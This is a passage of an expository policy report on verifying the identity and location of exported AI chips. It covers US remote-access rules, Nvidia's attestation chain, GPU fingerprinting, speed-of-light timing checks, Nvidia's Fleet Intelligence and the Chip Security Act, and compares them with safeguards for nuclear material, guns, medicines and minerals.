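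American law was slow to address rental because export controls had mainly covered goods, software and technology that somebody sends. BIS once advised that providing computing power was not an export, since the customer receives none of these. A January 2026 rule requires licence applicants to list remote users from China, Russia and six other places. A broader rule of November 2026 requires suppliers to get a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or certain other countries.

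The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. These would fit in 95 servers and draw about 1 MW, far too little power for a satellite search to identify them reliably.

The rule can apply to a chip that stays in the same rack. If a data centre in Malaysia replaces an American tenant with a Chinese one and goes over the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence. BIS expects the supplier to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, and treats a data centre that can't provide enough information as a red flag. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt, as long as the supplier reports the arrangement.

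It isn't clear that BIS has the authority to do all this. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the American law firm WilmerHale, notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, but Congress never passed the bill. BIS still maintains that a 2023 rule already prohibited the practice. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) says this may surprise many companies in China and Southeast Asia, which had apparently been free to rent chips they couldn't buy.

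Even if the rule survives in court, a customer could try to stay below the threshold by renting 700 H100s from each of ten data centres. BIS adds the sites together if they share work "as a unified whole", but each operator may see only its own tenant. If the tenants are ten newly registered companies, somebody has to discover that they share a parent. Inspectors have the same difficulty with shell companies that buy chips.

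The other four goods have no close equivalent to remote use. People must physically have a rifle or a medicine to use it. Commercial uranium enrichment is the closest, because an electricity company can pay a foreign plant to enrich its uranium without owning a centrifuge. But the plant has to ship the enriched uranium in a steel cylinder that inspectors can weigh and seal, whereas a customer who trains a large model on rented chips can download the model or carry it home on a portable drive.

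## How a chip proves its identity

Registries, customs declarations and rental contracts contain what somebody chose to write down. Many recent AI accelerators can instead prove their identity by calculation, because each one holds a secret number and can do calculations with it that nobody else can do. Engineers call this attestation. Nvidia developed it for customers who rent chips from a cloud company and want to know, before they upload confidential data, that the chip is genuine and runs approved software. An inspector wants to know much the same thing and, like the customer, can't assume that whoever controls the machine is honest.

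### Keys and certificates

Attestation uses a pair of very large numbers, a private key and a public key. The chip keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature on a message. Anyone who has the public key can check that the signature matches both the message and the key. On an H100, the two keys are related by a rule from a branch of mathematics called elliptic curves:

public key = private key × G

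Here G is a fixed point on a published curve, and multiplying means adding G to itself many times using the curve's rule for adding points. A computer can calculate the public key from the private key in a fraction of a second. For the 384-bit keys that Nvidia uses, the fastest known method of calculating the private key from the public key takes about 2^192 steps, which is too many for any existing computer.

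Nvidia burns a different private key into the fuses of each H100. It keeps the matching public key and uses it to make a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to that chip. Nvidia says chips in the Blackwell generation, which followed the H100's Hopper generation, never expose the private key to software, firmware or the host computer. The owner can have the chip sign a report but has no ordinary way to copy the key.

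Nvidia publishes only parts of the design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of the rest for the H100 by intercepting traffic between the chip and its driver, the software through which a computer operates it. They found that the chip doesn't sign reports with the fused key itself. When it starts, it mixes its fused secret with a measurement of its firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip) to produce a second key pair. The fused key then signs a certificate for the second pair, so there is a chain of five certificates:

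| Certificate | What it certifies | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The key that signs reports | The chip |
| Device identity | The key fused into this one chip | The chip |
| Provisioner | The Nvidia authority that signs device certificates | The driver |
| Model | The authority for that model of chip | The driver |
| Root | Nvidia itself | The verifier's own copy |

A counterfeiter could create a key pair and a certificate in seconds, but couldn't get Nvidia's signature on them. The verifier needs its own copy of the root certificate. Otherwise, a smuggler who had tampered with the driver could supply a false root with a consistent false chain below it.

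### One exchange, in order

The verifier is a program. It can run on the chip's own server, in a section of memory that the server's operator can't read, or on a remote service run by Nvidia. One exchange works like this:

1. The verifier picks a fresh random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the chip.
2. The chip assembles a report on its own state. On an H100 the report has 64 records, each with a hash of some component or setting. A hash is a short number that changes if anything in the original changes. The report also identifies the driver and firmware versions.
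3. The chip signs the report and the nonce together, and returns them.
4. The verifier confirms that the nonce is the one it just sent. A recording of an earlier reply fails at this point.
5. It checks the signature against the public key in the attestation certificate, then checks each certificate against the next one up, as far as the root.
6. It asks Nvidia's online service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
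7. It downloads Nvidia's signed list of expected hashes for those driver and firmware versions, and compares them with the report.

In practice, the H100's verifier fetches and checks the certificates before it requests the report, but the logic is the same. If the hashes don't match, the verifier treats the chip as not being in the expected state.

If a chip's key leaks, Nvidia can withdraw its approval of the chip by revoking its certificate. Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, which lists the results that its verifiers return, says the online service can report a certificate as good, revoked or unknown. Nvidia can also put a certificate on hold, which produces a warning. An export agency might ask Nvidia to revoke the certificates of smuggled chips, but the chips would still compute. They would only fail attestation, which a smuggler's customer probably doesn't care about.

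A failed check can also have an innocent cause. Technicians can repair some Hopper chips by blowing fuses to permanently switch off a faulty memory channel. The repair changes the chip's measurements, and older drivers don't recognise the change as legitimate, so attestation fails. Nvidia told customers that such a failure wasn't necessarily a security problem. A registry that relied on attestation would get some false alerts, as Europe's medicine scanners do, and an owner with something to hide could blame a failed check on a memory repair.

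### Which products can do it

The H100 was the first Nvidia accelerator to fully support attestation. The older V100 could check its own firmware at startup, but Nvidia added the on-chip hardware behind attestation only with Hopper, the H100's generation. A late 2024 reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?* described the version in the A100's generation, which came between the two, as more of a "proof-of-concept" and said that attestation was "effectively just Hopper". A rule that depended on attestation would therefore leave out the A100s still in use.

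Nvidia now lists the H100, H200, B200 and one server graphics card as supported, and elsewhere includes the B300. Its small desktop machine, the DGX Spark, lacks the feature even though it contains a Blackwell processor, according to another forum thread, *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*. That hardly matters to a regulator worried about large clusters.

The 72-chip Blackwell racks matter much more, and the evidence on them is less clear. According to the same forum reply, the gap was specific to the desktop chip, which implies that the racks have what they need. But Super Protocol (2026), a company that works with this technology, lists the GB200 and GB300 racks only as "expected", and says support for existing machines was announced on 21 October 2026. Most likely the keys were in the silicon from the start and the software came late. Nvidia promised the feature from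 the start for its next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72. VentureBeat calls it the first whole rack in which the processors, the accelerators and the links between them are all protected. The programme of the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) still lists, as a challenge, checking dozens of processors and switches as one system.

An owner can also leave the feature off. Nvidia says none of the functions specific to confidential computing are active in an H100's standard mode, and the chip can train models without them. To turn them on, the owner needs a suitable AMD or Intel processor in the same server and has to reset the chip. Nvidia reports that Blackwell chips with the protections on can run trained models at up to 98% of normal speed. So a government could require owners to use the feature without making their chips much less useful, but at present it has to rely on owners choosing to.

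Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, write that confidential mode disables the chip's test port. An inspector would read the ECID through that port, so she would have to ask for a restart between reading it and doing the check in confidential mode.

### What this adds to a serial number

A serial number never changes, so anyone who has seen it can copy it. A replica like the ones in the Super Micro case can't sign a random number that the inspector has just chosen, whatever sticker it has, and neither can a dead module. A cheaper working Nvidia chip could sign it, but the results would show the wrong hardware model and unique identifier. The registry would have to store each chip's certificate or public key along with its serial number, which is a small amount of data.

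However, somebody has to plug in the servers and start each one in the right mode, which is no easier in a warehouse than any other test of working equipment. A chip in a working data centre is much easier to test, and it can be tested remotely.

A missing reply is harder to interpret than a wrong one, because the chip may be in China but may also be broken, switched off or running in standard mode. Nvidia's design doesn't address this problem. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the threats it covers don't include denial of service, where somebody prevents the machine from working. A customer who gets no reply can rent from somebody else, but an inspector needs a rule that treats a missing reply as a violation after a set number of days.

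### What a valid reply leaves open

None of the fields in *GPU Claims* records who owns the chip, where it is or what it is computing.

A chip's attestation replies don't depend on who owns it, so they are still valid after it is sold. A registry can use them to confirm that chip 4,711 still exists and works, but someone still has to report the sale.

A valid signature doesn't prove that the chip is in the box being inspected. A smuggler could make a better dummy than the ones in the Super Micro warehouse by hiding a small computer and an internet connection in the box. The small computer would forward the inspector's random number to the real server in Shanghai, which would sign it and send the answer back, and every check would succeed. An inspector standing next to the box can disconnect it from all networks and ask again, but she would then need an offline verifier, and Nvidia warns that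 such a verifier's revocation data may be out of date. A verifier in another country can't disconnect the box, so it has to time the reply instead.

Nvidia's remote service gives it some information about where a chip is. The company's privacy notice says that it collects internet addresses along with each chip's unique identity. An address would be a useful lead in an investigation, but it could belong to the forwarding computer rather than the one containing the chip.

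The chip's report also covers its firmware and settings, which are the same whether the chip is training a language model or forecasting the weather. Confidential computing was meant to hide the customer's work from outsiders. A regulator who wanted proof of the workload would need the software above the firmware to produce further signed measurements, which is a much larger project.

The verifier also has to trust Nvidia. Every certificate chain ends at the company, so if it issued a false certificate for a key that isn't in any chip, the certificate would pass. This may not worry an American agency much, but it could worry a Chinese inspector under a treaty, who would be relying on an American company to certify American chips. Outsiders also can't easily examine the mechanism. Gu and colleagues couldn't determine which of two security processors inside the H100 produces the report, because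 Nvidia's talks and patents conflict, although they consider the difference harmless since both processors are inside the protected part of the chip.

### Seals, cameras, codes and locks

Nuclear inspectors have used cryptographic proof for years. The IAEA's electronic seals and modern surveillance cameras hold secret keys, and a camera signs its pictures so that nobody can replace a day's footage with an old recording. The camera's housing is designed to show signs of tampering, because someone who opened it might get the key. An accelerator proves its identity in a similar way. But the camera's signature proves only which camera took a picture and that nobody altered it. The plutonium itself has no key, so if workers put the wrong drum in the store, later pictures will show the wrong drum and still carry valid signatures.

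The online check of a medicine pack involves no cryptographic reply. Anyone can copy the code on the pack, so the proof depends on the database. A drug company could fit each box with a small radio chip that replies to a new cryptographic challenge each time, as some makers of luxury goods do with handbags. The chip would cost far more than a printed code, and it would still authenticate only the box and not the medicine inside.

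A "smart gun" has an electronic lock that checks whether its user is authorised, for example by a fingerprint or a radio signal from a watch, but the gun usually proves nothing about itself to anyone else. In 2017 a hacker known as Plore showed that he could fire one such pistol, the Armatix iP1, without its watch by holding about $15 worth of magnets against it, which moved the part that blocked the firing pin. A lock added to a mechanical object can generally be bypassed mechanically, and the gun then works like an ordinary one.

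Unlike nuclear material, weapons, medicines and minerals, an AI accelerator can carry a cryptographic key on the same piece of silicon as the circuits that do the valuable work. A smuggler can move a sticker from a server to a wooden box, but he can't cut the key out of the chip and keep the rest working. Ore and gold can't hold a key internally, so for a mineral such as tantalum the key could only go on the container.

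### Is this unique to chips?

The AI chip is more or less the only one of the five goods that can prove its identity with a built-in key. A portable missile is the likeliest exception, because it can't home in on an aircraft without its electronics, and a manufacturer could put a key in the guidance processor. Guns, tablets, metal and nuclear material can't prove their identity this way.

Other electronics have this ability too, so the claim is wrong if it means that only AI accelerators do. A bank card does something similar in a shop, where the terminal sends it an unpredictable number and the card computes a reply with a secret key. CNAS lists other examples. Google remotely verifies that the chips in its data centres haven't been compromised, and many video games use a security chip in the player's computer to detect cheating. iPhones and MacBooks have a security module that allows only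 legitimate operating systems to run. *RFC 9334*, from the internet standards body IETF, describes a general architecture for this, which a network might use to admit only devices that can show they are in good order.

Nvidia's network equipment can attest too. The company's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers several of its network cards and a switch chip. This could help a regulator, because a large cluster needs thousands of fast network cards as well as accelerators, and a registry of both would be harder to falsify than a registry of either alone.

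Accelerators are unusual because they are worth tracking and can also attest to their identity. Phones can attest too, but governments don't try to track each one across borders. Plutonium is worth tracking, but it has no built-in way to respond to an identity check.

### Can somebody steal the key?

If anybody copies a chip's private key, the scheme fails for that chip. An ordinary laptop could then sign whatever the verifier sent, and the chip could go anywhere. Researchers with physical access have extracted attestation keys from some hardware. Nertney and Mandakolathur say Nvidia's protections are not meant to withstand "sophisticated physical attacks", and CNAS makes the same point about commercial security features in general. The designers of these features mostly expected attacks by a dishonest cloud employee, not by a state laboratory that could work on a chip for months.

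Tee and Happel (2026) write in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that a focused ion beam or a laser scanning microscope could "potentially" extract the keys. The ion beam could also forge an ECID. Gu and colleagues note that opening a modern accelerator's package to probe the connections inside is difficult and likely to ruin the silicon.

A smuggler needs to extract a chip's key without destroying the chip. If he destroys an H100 to get its key, he can pretend that the chip is still in Malaysia, but he can no longer send it to China. Because each chip has its own key, he also has to repeat the extraction for every chip he diverts. If each attempt had a 10% chance of ruining the chip, he would lose about 100 of every 1,000 chips, worth $3 million at $30,000 each, and he would also have to pay for laboratory time. Given the premiums that Chinese buyers pay, this might still be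 profitable if the method were quick. Nobody has published a method for these chips that would let us estimate the cost.

A stolen key is also hard to notice. A broken nuclear seal shows visible damage, but a copied key produces the same kind of signatures as the original. Nvidia can revoke a certificate only after someone discovers the theft.

### Fingerprints instead of keys

Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by its unintended physical variations. Two H200 chips have the same design, but tiny variations in manufacturing make some of their circuits slightly faster than others. If a program can measure those differences, it can identify a chip without a key that someone could steal.

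Tee and Happel's program identifies an Nvidia accelerator by racing its processing units against each other. The chip has over a hundred of these units, and in each one a thread (a single stream of instructions) waits briefly and then tries to add one to a shared counter. The value a thread reads shows how many others got there first. After many rounds, the values from all the units form the chip's fingerprint. Earlier researchers had used a similar race to tell graphics chips apart. Tee and Happel refined it by trial and error because Nvidia doesn't publish enough about the chip's internals for them to predict the result.

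If the fingerprint never changed, the owner could record it once and replay it, as with a serial number. So the program takes a random number, called a seed, that sets the waiting times and determines which thread in each unit takes part. A different seed produces a different fingerprint on the same chip. Before a chip is sold, the manufacturer would run the program with many seeds and record the results. Later the verifier would send one of those seeds, compare the reply with the record, and never use that seed again.

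To compare two fingerprints, Tee and Happel add up the differences at each position:

distance = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + …

If one run gives 3, 1, 2 and another gives 2, 1, 3, the distance between them is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. Runs on the same chip should be closer together than runs on different chips.

The researchers rented 24 H200s from a cloud service and ran the program ten times per chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For each chip and seed, they treated eight runs as the manufacturer's record and the other two as later checks. The closest recorded fingerprint belonged to the right chip 98.8% of the time, compared with about 4% for guessing. The errors came from occasional noisy runs. When the program ran twice and the verifier used the better match, accuracy rose to 100%. In a separate test with eight chips and 16 seeds, different seeds gave clearly different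 fingerprints.

This is a promising result from a small test. The 95% confidence interval for the 100% figure has a lower bound of 98.5%, and with a million chips, an error rate of 1.5% would mean 15,000 wrong results in every round of checks. All the runs came from the same 24 chips, so the interval is a weak guide to how other chips would behave. Tee and Happel expect larger numbers of chips to need more runs per chip.

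The task will also be different in use. They asked which of 24 known chips had produced a fingerprint. A registry would have to check whether a reply came from one particular chip, and set a maximum distance for a match. With a generous limit, an owner with 10,000 accelerators might find one close enough to pass for the chip he sold, but if the limit is strict, genuine chips will fail whenever a run is noisy.

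Nobody knows yet how stable the fingerprints are. Tee and Happel say chips need to be tested after transport, after restarts and at different temperatures. Years of heavy use could also change the fingerprints, because circuits slow down with age, perhaps unevenly. The scratches inside the IAEA's metal seals are a similar kind of fingerprint, but they don't change with room temperature.

An attacker might also predict the answer. The method is secure only if nobody can simulate a chip accurately and quickly enough to produce its fingerprint without the chip present. Tee and Happel haven't shown this, and say that doing so would take repeated attempts to break the method, preferably with Nvidia's help.

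The running time is a problem if the verifier also wants to limit how far away the chip could be. An owner who made the 2.9-second program 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal to travel about 2,900 km through optical fibre and back.

Recording the fingerprints takes time too. Daily checks for five years would use up about 1,800 seeds. At eight runs per seed, the manufacturer would have to run each chip for nearly 12 hours before selling it, compared with less than two hours for weekly checks. The manufacturer would also have to keep the records secret, because anyone who stole them could use them to pass the checks without the chip.

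Because the method is only software, it might work on A100s and other chips that can't attest, though Tee and Happel tested only H200s. For chips already in use, somebody would have to collect the first fingerprints while certain which chip was producing them. BIS could do that when an owner sent a chip in for a random check. To counter attackers, Tee and Happel suggest developing many fingerprinting programs and holding some back, so that an owner who had defeated the known ones would still have to fear a new one. The manufacturer would also need to run the reserve programs on every chip before sale and keep them secret for as long as the chips last.

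## How a chip's location can be checked

A signed reply identifies the chip that sent it, but that chip could be anywhere with an internet connection. On 1 October 2026 American authorities arrested a man accused of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China with paperwork that gave their destinations as Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). False papers would be much less useful to smugglers if BIS could check each server's location remotely. A phone can find its location by satellite, but a chip in a data centre usually can't.

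### Satellites, phone masts and internet addresses

A phone works out its position by comparing signals from several GPS satellites, about 20,000 km up. The signals are extremely weak when they reach the ground, and a data centre's roof, metal racks and electrical noise can block or interfere with them. An owner could put an antenna on the roof and run a cable to the servers, but the chip would have to rely on whatever signal came down the cable, which the owner could fake.

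Civilian GPS signals are also easy to imitate because they aren't encrypted. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites researchers who faked GPS signals with equipment that cost about $200. In 2013 a team from the University of Texas used false signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course while its instruments showed nothing wrong. Some receivers resist false signals, but they typically need extra parts, such as several antennas, and an AI chip has little room for them.

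A server's internet address, nearby phone masts and wifi networks can also indicate where it is, but all three are easy to fake. For example, an owner can give a server in Shenzhen a Malaysian internet address by sending its traffic through a rented computer in Malaysia. IAPS thinks such methods are probably good enough to check companies that are very worried about getting caught, but not anyone with a strong reason to cheat.

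### Timing the reply

Delay-based location verification relies on the speed of light, which an owner can't change. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond (ms), roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number, and the chip sends back a signed reply. The landmark times the whole round trip on its own clock, because the owner might tamper with the chip's clock. In t milliseconds the signal can have covered at most 200t km, out and back, so the chip is no farther away than half of that:

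greatest possible distance = 200 × t ÷ 2 = 100t km

Suppose a company claims its chips are in Singapore, and one of them responds to a Singapore landmark in 4 ms. The chip must be within 400 km of the landmark, so it could be in Singapore, Kuala Lumpur or Indonesia. It can't be in China, because even Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 km away.

Radio waves cross air at almost 300 km per millisecond, close to the speed of light in a vacuum. They are faster than light in ordinary fibre, so trading firms use microwave links to send orders between Chicago and New York. A cautious verifier can assume that a smuggler has a link this fast, which raises the limit to 150t km. No signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, so the smuggler can't get around this limit by spending more. The 4 ms reply then puts the chip within 600 km, still far from China.

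| Reply to a Singapore landmark | Limit in fibre | Limit in a vacuum | Could the chip be in China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ms | 400 km | 600 km | No |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | 2,250 km | Only with a link faster than fibre |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | Yes |
| 200 ms | 20,000 km | 30,000 km | Yes, or anywhere else on Earth |

The time the chip spends calculating also increases its maximum possible distance from the landmark. If it took 20 ms to produce a signature, the fibre limit would grow by 2,000 km. The verifier could subtract the usual calculation time, but an owner who found a way to calculate faster could then make the chip seem closer than it is. Splitting the exchange in two would be safer. The chip and the landmark could first use slow signatures to agree on a shared secret, and the landmark could then time a much simpler calculation that requires the secret.

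### Slow networks and nearby borders

Internet traffic seldom takes the shortest route. In an example from IAPS, data sent from Moscow to New York, which are about 7,500 km apart, travelled 11,050 km through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki. Detours and congestion make chips look farther away than they are. After some experiments with real network timings, IAPS suspected that more than half of chips at their declared locations might fail a test that used the speed of light in a vacuum as its limit.

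More landmarks would narrow down a chip's location. A chip in Bangkok might take 25 ms to answer a landmark in Singapore, which wouldn't rule out China. If it answered a landmark in Bangkok in 2 ms, it would be within 300 km of that landmark even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, and the Chinese border is about 800 km from the city. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), previous research indicates that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide.

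Checking a chip's location is harder near a border. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so under the vacuum limit a chip there would have to respond to a local landmark in less than 1 ms to show it is not in China. That would take a fast and fairly direct connection.

A verifier can combine several landmarks by drawing a circle around each one and finding the area where they all overlap. Some methods also estimate a position from typical network delays. IAPS cites one such method with a median error of less than 10 km where landmarks are plentiful. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports mandatory checks, says timing can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km).

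These estimates are more precise than an upper limit, but less secure. Suppose a verifier finds that ordinary internet replies cover only 60 km per millisecond, instead of the theoretical 100. A chip in Shenzhen with a direct private fibre line could reply to a message from Singapore in as little as 26 ms. The verifier would wrongly conclude that the chip was within 1,560 km of Singapore, and so outside China. For export controls, the upper limit is the better choice, even though it is less precise.

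### What an owner can fake

An owner can easily delay a chip's reply. A chip in Shenzhen could take 80 ms to answer a query from Singapore if its owner sent the reply on a long detour, but it could never answer in less than 26 ms by fibre, or about 17 ms at the speed of light in a vacuum. At fibre speed, an 80 ms reply shows only that the chip is within 8,000 km of Singapore, an area that includes both Malaysia and China. The delay makes the result less precise and doesn't help the owner prove that the chip is in Malaysia.

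The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues that such a vague result would be suspicious. That is true only if honest owners can nearly always get a more precise one, which depends on having enough landmarks nearby. The rule should also require the owner to prove that the chip was in a permitted area. Otherwise BIS would have to prove that it was in China, which timing can't establish.

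Hoefer objects that users could send location signals through proxy networks. This works against checks of internet addresses, but it doesn't defeat a timing check, because a proxy in Malaysia can't shorten the trip to a chip in China. If a dummy box forwarded an inspector's random number to Shanghai, its reply would also arrive too late.

This method works only if the chip alone can produce the timed reply. If a landmark timed the server's ordinary processor and accepted the chip's signature separately, a computer in Malaysia could answer quickly while a chip in China supplied the signature. Someone who stole a chip's key could also answer from a laptop. Avellar and Grunewald add that an adversary who took over a landmark could falsify the times, so a verifier shouldn't rely on only one landmark.

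### Chips that don't answer

A chip can reply only when it is switched on and connected, so the method can't follow chips in transit or in a warehouse. Timing alone might not have exposed the alleged Super Micro scheme, because the servers were supposedly still in storage and nobody would have expected them to reply. A registry could set a deadline for a chip's first reply, such as 60 days after delivery. Company-1 would then have had to explain why thousands of servers had not replied. But an honest company can also miss the deadline, for example because its data centre is waiting for a power connection.

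CNAS gives the example of a smuggler who installs chips for an inspection and then ships them on. Such a smuggler would be easier to catch because chips that had been responding every day would all stop at about the same time.

Working chips also stop responding during repairs, power cuts and network faults. If 1% of an owner's 10,000 chips were unreachable on a typical day, BIS would see 100 unresponsive chips from that owner alone. Waiting a week before raising an alarm would rule out most of these harmless cases. A smuggler could have flown the chips abroad by then, but BIS would still know which owner to question soon after they disappeared.

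Some owners keep their chips off the internet for security. Supporters of mandatory checks would let these owners use periodic on-site audits instead, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. A smuggler could claim to need the same exception, so BIS should make owners apply for it before delivery.

A prompt reply doesn't show who is using the chip, so it can't reveal remote rental. It also can't reliably detect a short move, because shifting the chip 10 km changes the round-trip time by only 0.1 ms. BIS would need other evidence to enforce its licence rule for transfers within countries such as Malaysia.

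### Costs, trials and Nvidia's software

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or $5,000 to $25,000 per landmark if the network had 500 landmarks. IAPS had earlier put the whole cost at less than $1 million for several years, perhaps because it assumed a smaller network. Even $12.5 million would buy only about 420 accelerators at $30,000 each.

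Timing checks can also cover every chip instead of a sample, because they put only a light load on a network of servers. A million chips that each answered once a day would send an average of about 12 replies a second.

The engineering looks manageable too. James Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer now at the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, told AI Frontiers that he didn't think it would be much work for Nvidia. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version has worked on H100s. That result is good evidence that a chip can do the calculation and reply, but much weaker evidence that the system would withstand years of attacks by well-paid smugglers.

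In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, compared ways to verify a chip's location and found timing the cheapest. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports this in its summary of an MIT Technology Review article. The magazine also considered this kind of check harder to evade than site inspections or sworn statements.

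In December 2025 Nvidia introduced its own version, Fleet Intelligence, which customers can install to monitor their chips across several data centres. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that, according to an Nvidia official, the software estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to offer it first on Blackwell chips and was looking for ways to support the H100 and A100 generations. The A100 will be harder to support than the H100 because it can't fully attest to its identity.

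The software also collects data on power use, temperature and configuration, according to the Vietnamese CafeF report *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách*. A certificate built into the chip authenticates the data, which then goes to Nvidia. Customers run the software on their own machines, so how well it works against a dishonest customer depends on whether the timed reply has to come from the chip itself.

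On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for overseas cloud companies that specialise in AI. CafeF reports that the rule applies to all of them, but CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says "some". The Commerce Department will be able to use the results in audits, and Nvidia will check customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, which is about 0.5% of the world's leading AI chips.

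### Inspectors, cameras and hidden trackers

Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection and timing as equally effective, but inspection takes far more labour and intrudes more on the owner. Unlike timing, it works on chips that are offline or still in their boxes. They suggest using timing continuously, checking by video occasionally, and sending inspectors when an export is especially risky or something looks wrong. The Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think even this wouldn't fully close the gap in its resources.

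In a video check, an auditor directs an employee to walk through the data centre with a camera. The auditor might ask to see a particular rack or have the employee hold up a code. Unexpected requests make it hard to use an old recording, though AI programs that generate video in real time are a growing threat. Avellar and Grunewald suggest pairing fixed cameras with a "laser curtain", a nuclear safeguards tool that uses laser scanners to detect anything crossing an invisible boundary. Anyone who faked the video would then have to fake the laser readings too.

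Chips are harder to track after they leave the factory. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, companies used to have employees watch a production run and then follow the chips to their destination, accounting for every sealed crate. This is expensive, and the employees could abuse their position.

A hidden tracker can also help show where a chip is. In August 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that American officials had secretly put trackers in selected shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers. Some trackers were the size of a smartphone, and in one case officials put large trackers on the boxes and hid smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers.

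A tracker has its own battery and radio, so it can report its location from a lorry while the chips are switched off. But the battery runs out, and a data centre's walls can block its signals. Smugglers also know to look for trackers. Officials can use a few to build a case against a suspect, but if every server had one, a smuggler would remove it before shipping the server on.

### The Chip Security Act

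Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a House version six days later. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location verification for advanced AI chips sold abroad. According to CSIS, exporters would also have to report any credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

The bill refers to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when it becomes law, without prescribing a technology. Infobae lists three options: signals from the chip, inspections of the site, and sworn statements by companies. These differ greatly in strength. Smugglers who are willing to stage thousands of dummy servers would hardly hesitate to swear a false statement. The law could therefore achieve a lot or very little, depending on what the department accepts.

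As introduced, the bill gave the department 180 days after enactment to impose the location requirement, and a year to assess what other security mechanisms chips might need. The final text may set different deadlines.

The department couldn't require a "kill switch", a feature for disabling a chip remotely. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and co-sponsor of the House version, wanted to go further. In 2025 Reuters reported that he was planning a bill to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. He now intends to propose in 2027 that every advanced processor must verify a licence before it connects. A location check can show that a chip is missing, but only a lock could stop it from working. However, a lock would make false alarms much more disruptive, because a network fault that locked a few chips in a cluster of 10,000 could interrupt the whole training run.

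The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026. By November it was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 4 December the journalist Maggie Eastland reported that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, had agreed to include it in the final defence bill with "minimal changes". Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century. Eastland described the requirement as "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", which again suggests that the department will have a wide choice.

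### The dispute over mandatory checks

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Foster later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had been much more positive in private and had assured him the company could comply. They never put this in writing, he said, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed it.

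Foster has an interest in giving this account, but Nvidia's announcement of 30 November makes it easier to believe. It is hard for Nvidia to call location checks infeasible when it requires its own customers to use them. The industry still reasonably objects that nobody has tested the checks on millions of chips against determined smugglers.

Nvidia has also argued that the checks have little value because smuggling is "a drop in the ocean" compared with the computing capacity China already has. If Epoch AI's estimate of China's smuggled chips is even roughly right, Nvidia is wrong about the scale of smuggling.

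China's cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as backdoors and give the United States access to secure systems, which Nvidia denies. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that a backdoor is hidden and undocumented, whereas the owner would control the location software and could see what it did. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers that timing would not reveal what a customer was doing with the chip.

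Burga's reply is convincing for a simple timing check, which needs only a random number and an answer that proves the chip's identity. It is less convincing for Fleet Intelligence, because data on power use and temperature can show how busy a chip is. Foreign governments may also dislike an American company tracking chips on their territory, even if the company never sees the data the chips process.

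Other critics compare the proposal to the Clipper Chip, a phone encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s. The government would have held keys that let it listen to calls. The comparison is a bit unfair, because a location check wouldn't give anyone access to a customer's data. But owners would again have to trust that a device did only what its maker claimed. The department could make that easier by limiting the data that chips may send.

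Supporters think location checks could also benefit exporters. If the United States could verify where chips were, it might approve more sales to countries with a high risk of smuggling instead of restricting sales to those countries as a whole. This is plausible, but the bill doesn't guarantee it.

### Tracking devices for the other four goods

Plutonium, rifles, pills and ore can't send a reply to be timed, so someone would have to attach a device with a battery, a radio and a secret key. The check would then locate the device rather than the item itself.

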